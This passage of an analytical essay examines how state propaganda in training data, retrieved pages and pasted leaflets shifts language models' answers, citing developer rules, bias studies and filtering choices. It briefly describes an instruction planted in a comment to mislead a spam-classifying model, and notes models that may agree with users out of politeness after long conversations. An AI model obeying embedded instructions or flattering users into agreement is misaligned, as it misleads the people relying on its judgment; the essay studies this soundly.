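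The developers' rules address part of this. OpenAI tells its models that quoted text, attachments and search results have no authority by default, so models should treat any instructions in them only as information. In one of its examples, a model has to decide whether a comment is spam, and it should ignore a statement in the comment telling language models that it isn't. This protects against text that contains instructions, but the ministry's leaflet contains a false claim and no instructions, so an assistant can follow the rule and still repeat the claim.

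Askell and Carlsmith have the same rule about instructions, and they also ask for appropriate scepticism towards low-quality or unreliable websites. To apply this, a model must know which websites are unreliable, which it can learn only in training or from other pages it retrieves. A model that had never seen the ministry's earlier leaflets would have less reason to distrust the new one.

### State media in the training data

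State media in the training data raise a different problem, because blocking a page can't remove their influence. They are also a better test of the exposure view than 4chan posts in one respect, since much state propaganda is polite enough to pass a toxicity filter.

There is enough propaganda to matter for training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from state media. It labels outlets using an existing classification of state media and doesn't judge whether outlets or articles are truthful. This is sensible because state media also publish weather forecasts and football results, but it means that the number of articles from state outlets is not a measure of how much propaganda a training set contains.

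Hannah Waight and colleagues have studied most directly how propaganda in training data affects models' answers. In open training data, they found text that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. When they gave an open model additional pretraining on such text, it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. They also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more favourable. Across countries, models tended to be more positive about governments in the languages of places with less press freedom.

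The experiment with additional pretraining is the strongest part of this evidence because it changes the training data and then measures the model's opinions rather than its toxicity. Someone who asks about a political leader, like the pupil who asks about bread, isn't requesting an imitation, so a more favourable answer is a sign that the model has adopted the view. The comparison between languages is weaker, since Chinese and English sources differ in many ways besides state control. But it fits the idea that a model answers according to the voices its prompt suggests, with the language of the question as the cue.

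Censorship adds to this influence by removing opposing views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model meant to serve European languages more equally, explains why its developers filtered Russian-language text with special care. Most Russian web text comes from inside Russia, where the law suppresses views that contradict the state's. After Russia expanded its restrictions on so-called LGBT propaganda in 2023, publicly disagreeing with the official position effectively became a crime. Russian text on the subject will therefore tend to express one opinion, and the developers point out that this reflects legal suppression rather than a consensus in society.

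This makes it less likely that propaganda and its refutations will reach a model together. Some replies are missing because people were afraid to write them, and model developers can't tell how many by counting the documents that exist. The refutations may exist in other languages, and a capable model might apply them to a question in Russian. It might also answer from the Russian text alone, much as the models trained only on old newspapers repeat the assumptions of their period.

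TildeOpen's developers removed material both by source and by topic. To choose which sources to exclude, they could draw on official decisions, such as those of Latvia's media regulator, which has restricted access to domains linked to Russian state-controlled media. Filtering by topic catches ordinary web pages that repeat the Russian official line, but it presumably also removes work by some of the few Russian writers who dissent. The choice of sources is also political, since a developer in Moscow would draw up a different list.

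Training data doesn't explain every bias that looks like state propaganda. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, was more biased towards Beijing's position in English than in Chinese, with a magnitude of 40 percentage points, the largest of any model tested. If the mix of training data were the cause, one would expect the bias to be at least as strong in Chinese, where more of the text comes from mainland China.

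The paper suggests that the developers may have deliberately tuned the English answers, in line with China's efforts to influence foreign audiences, but calls this speculative. The cause may also be less deliberate. For instance, post-training may have covered political questions differently in the two languages. Either way, a finished model's opinions are not enough to show that it adopted them in pretraining. A company can deliberately train a model to repeat a government's position, or a claim can be added to the prompt, as someone at xAI apparently did with the South African claim.

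Governments can also require changes by law. When local law requires the assistant to leave something out of an answer, OpenAI requires it to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The user then at least knows there is more to find out. Bias from the training data comes with no such notice, and the model itself may represent it as fact.

### Whether persuasive text changes a model's stated views

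If a user pastes a ministry's propaganda leaflet into a conversation and later asks about the country's bread shortage, the leaflet may affect the model's answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) measured this kind of effect by asking models for their views before and after a long conversation or a period of reading. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions of safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side.

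These changes are large, though they last only as long as the conversation. They don't establish that the models were manipulated, because a good argument ought to change a reader's mind too. A fair test would compare sound arguments with deceptive ones of equal length. If a propaganda leaflet changed the model's views as much as a historian's article did, the model's understanding of propaganda would be giving it little protection.

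The stated views may also partly reflect politeness. After ten rounds with someone who holds a position firmly, a model may agree because that is how such conversations usually go. Whether the model has adopted the view or is only being polite hardly matters to a person who just wants to talk, but it matters a great deal when the assistant acts on what it has read. An assistant that collects pages about the shortage for the official and then drafts the rationing rules has the ministry's claims in its prompt while it writes, and nobody has asked whether it believes them.
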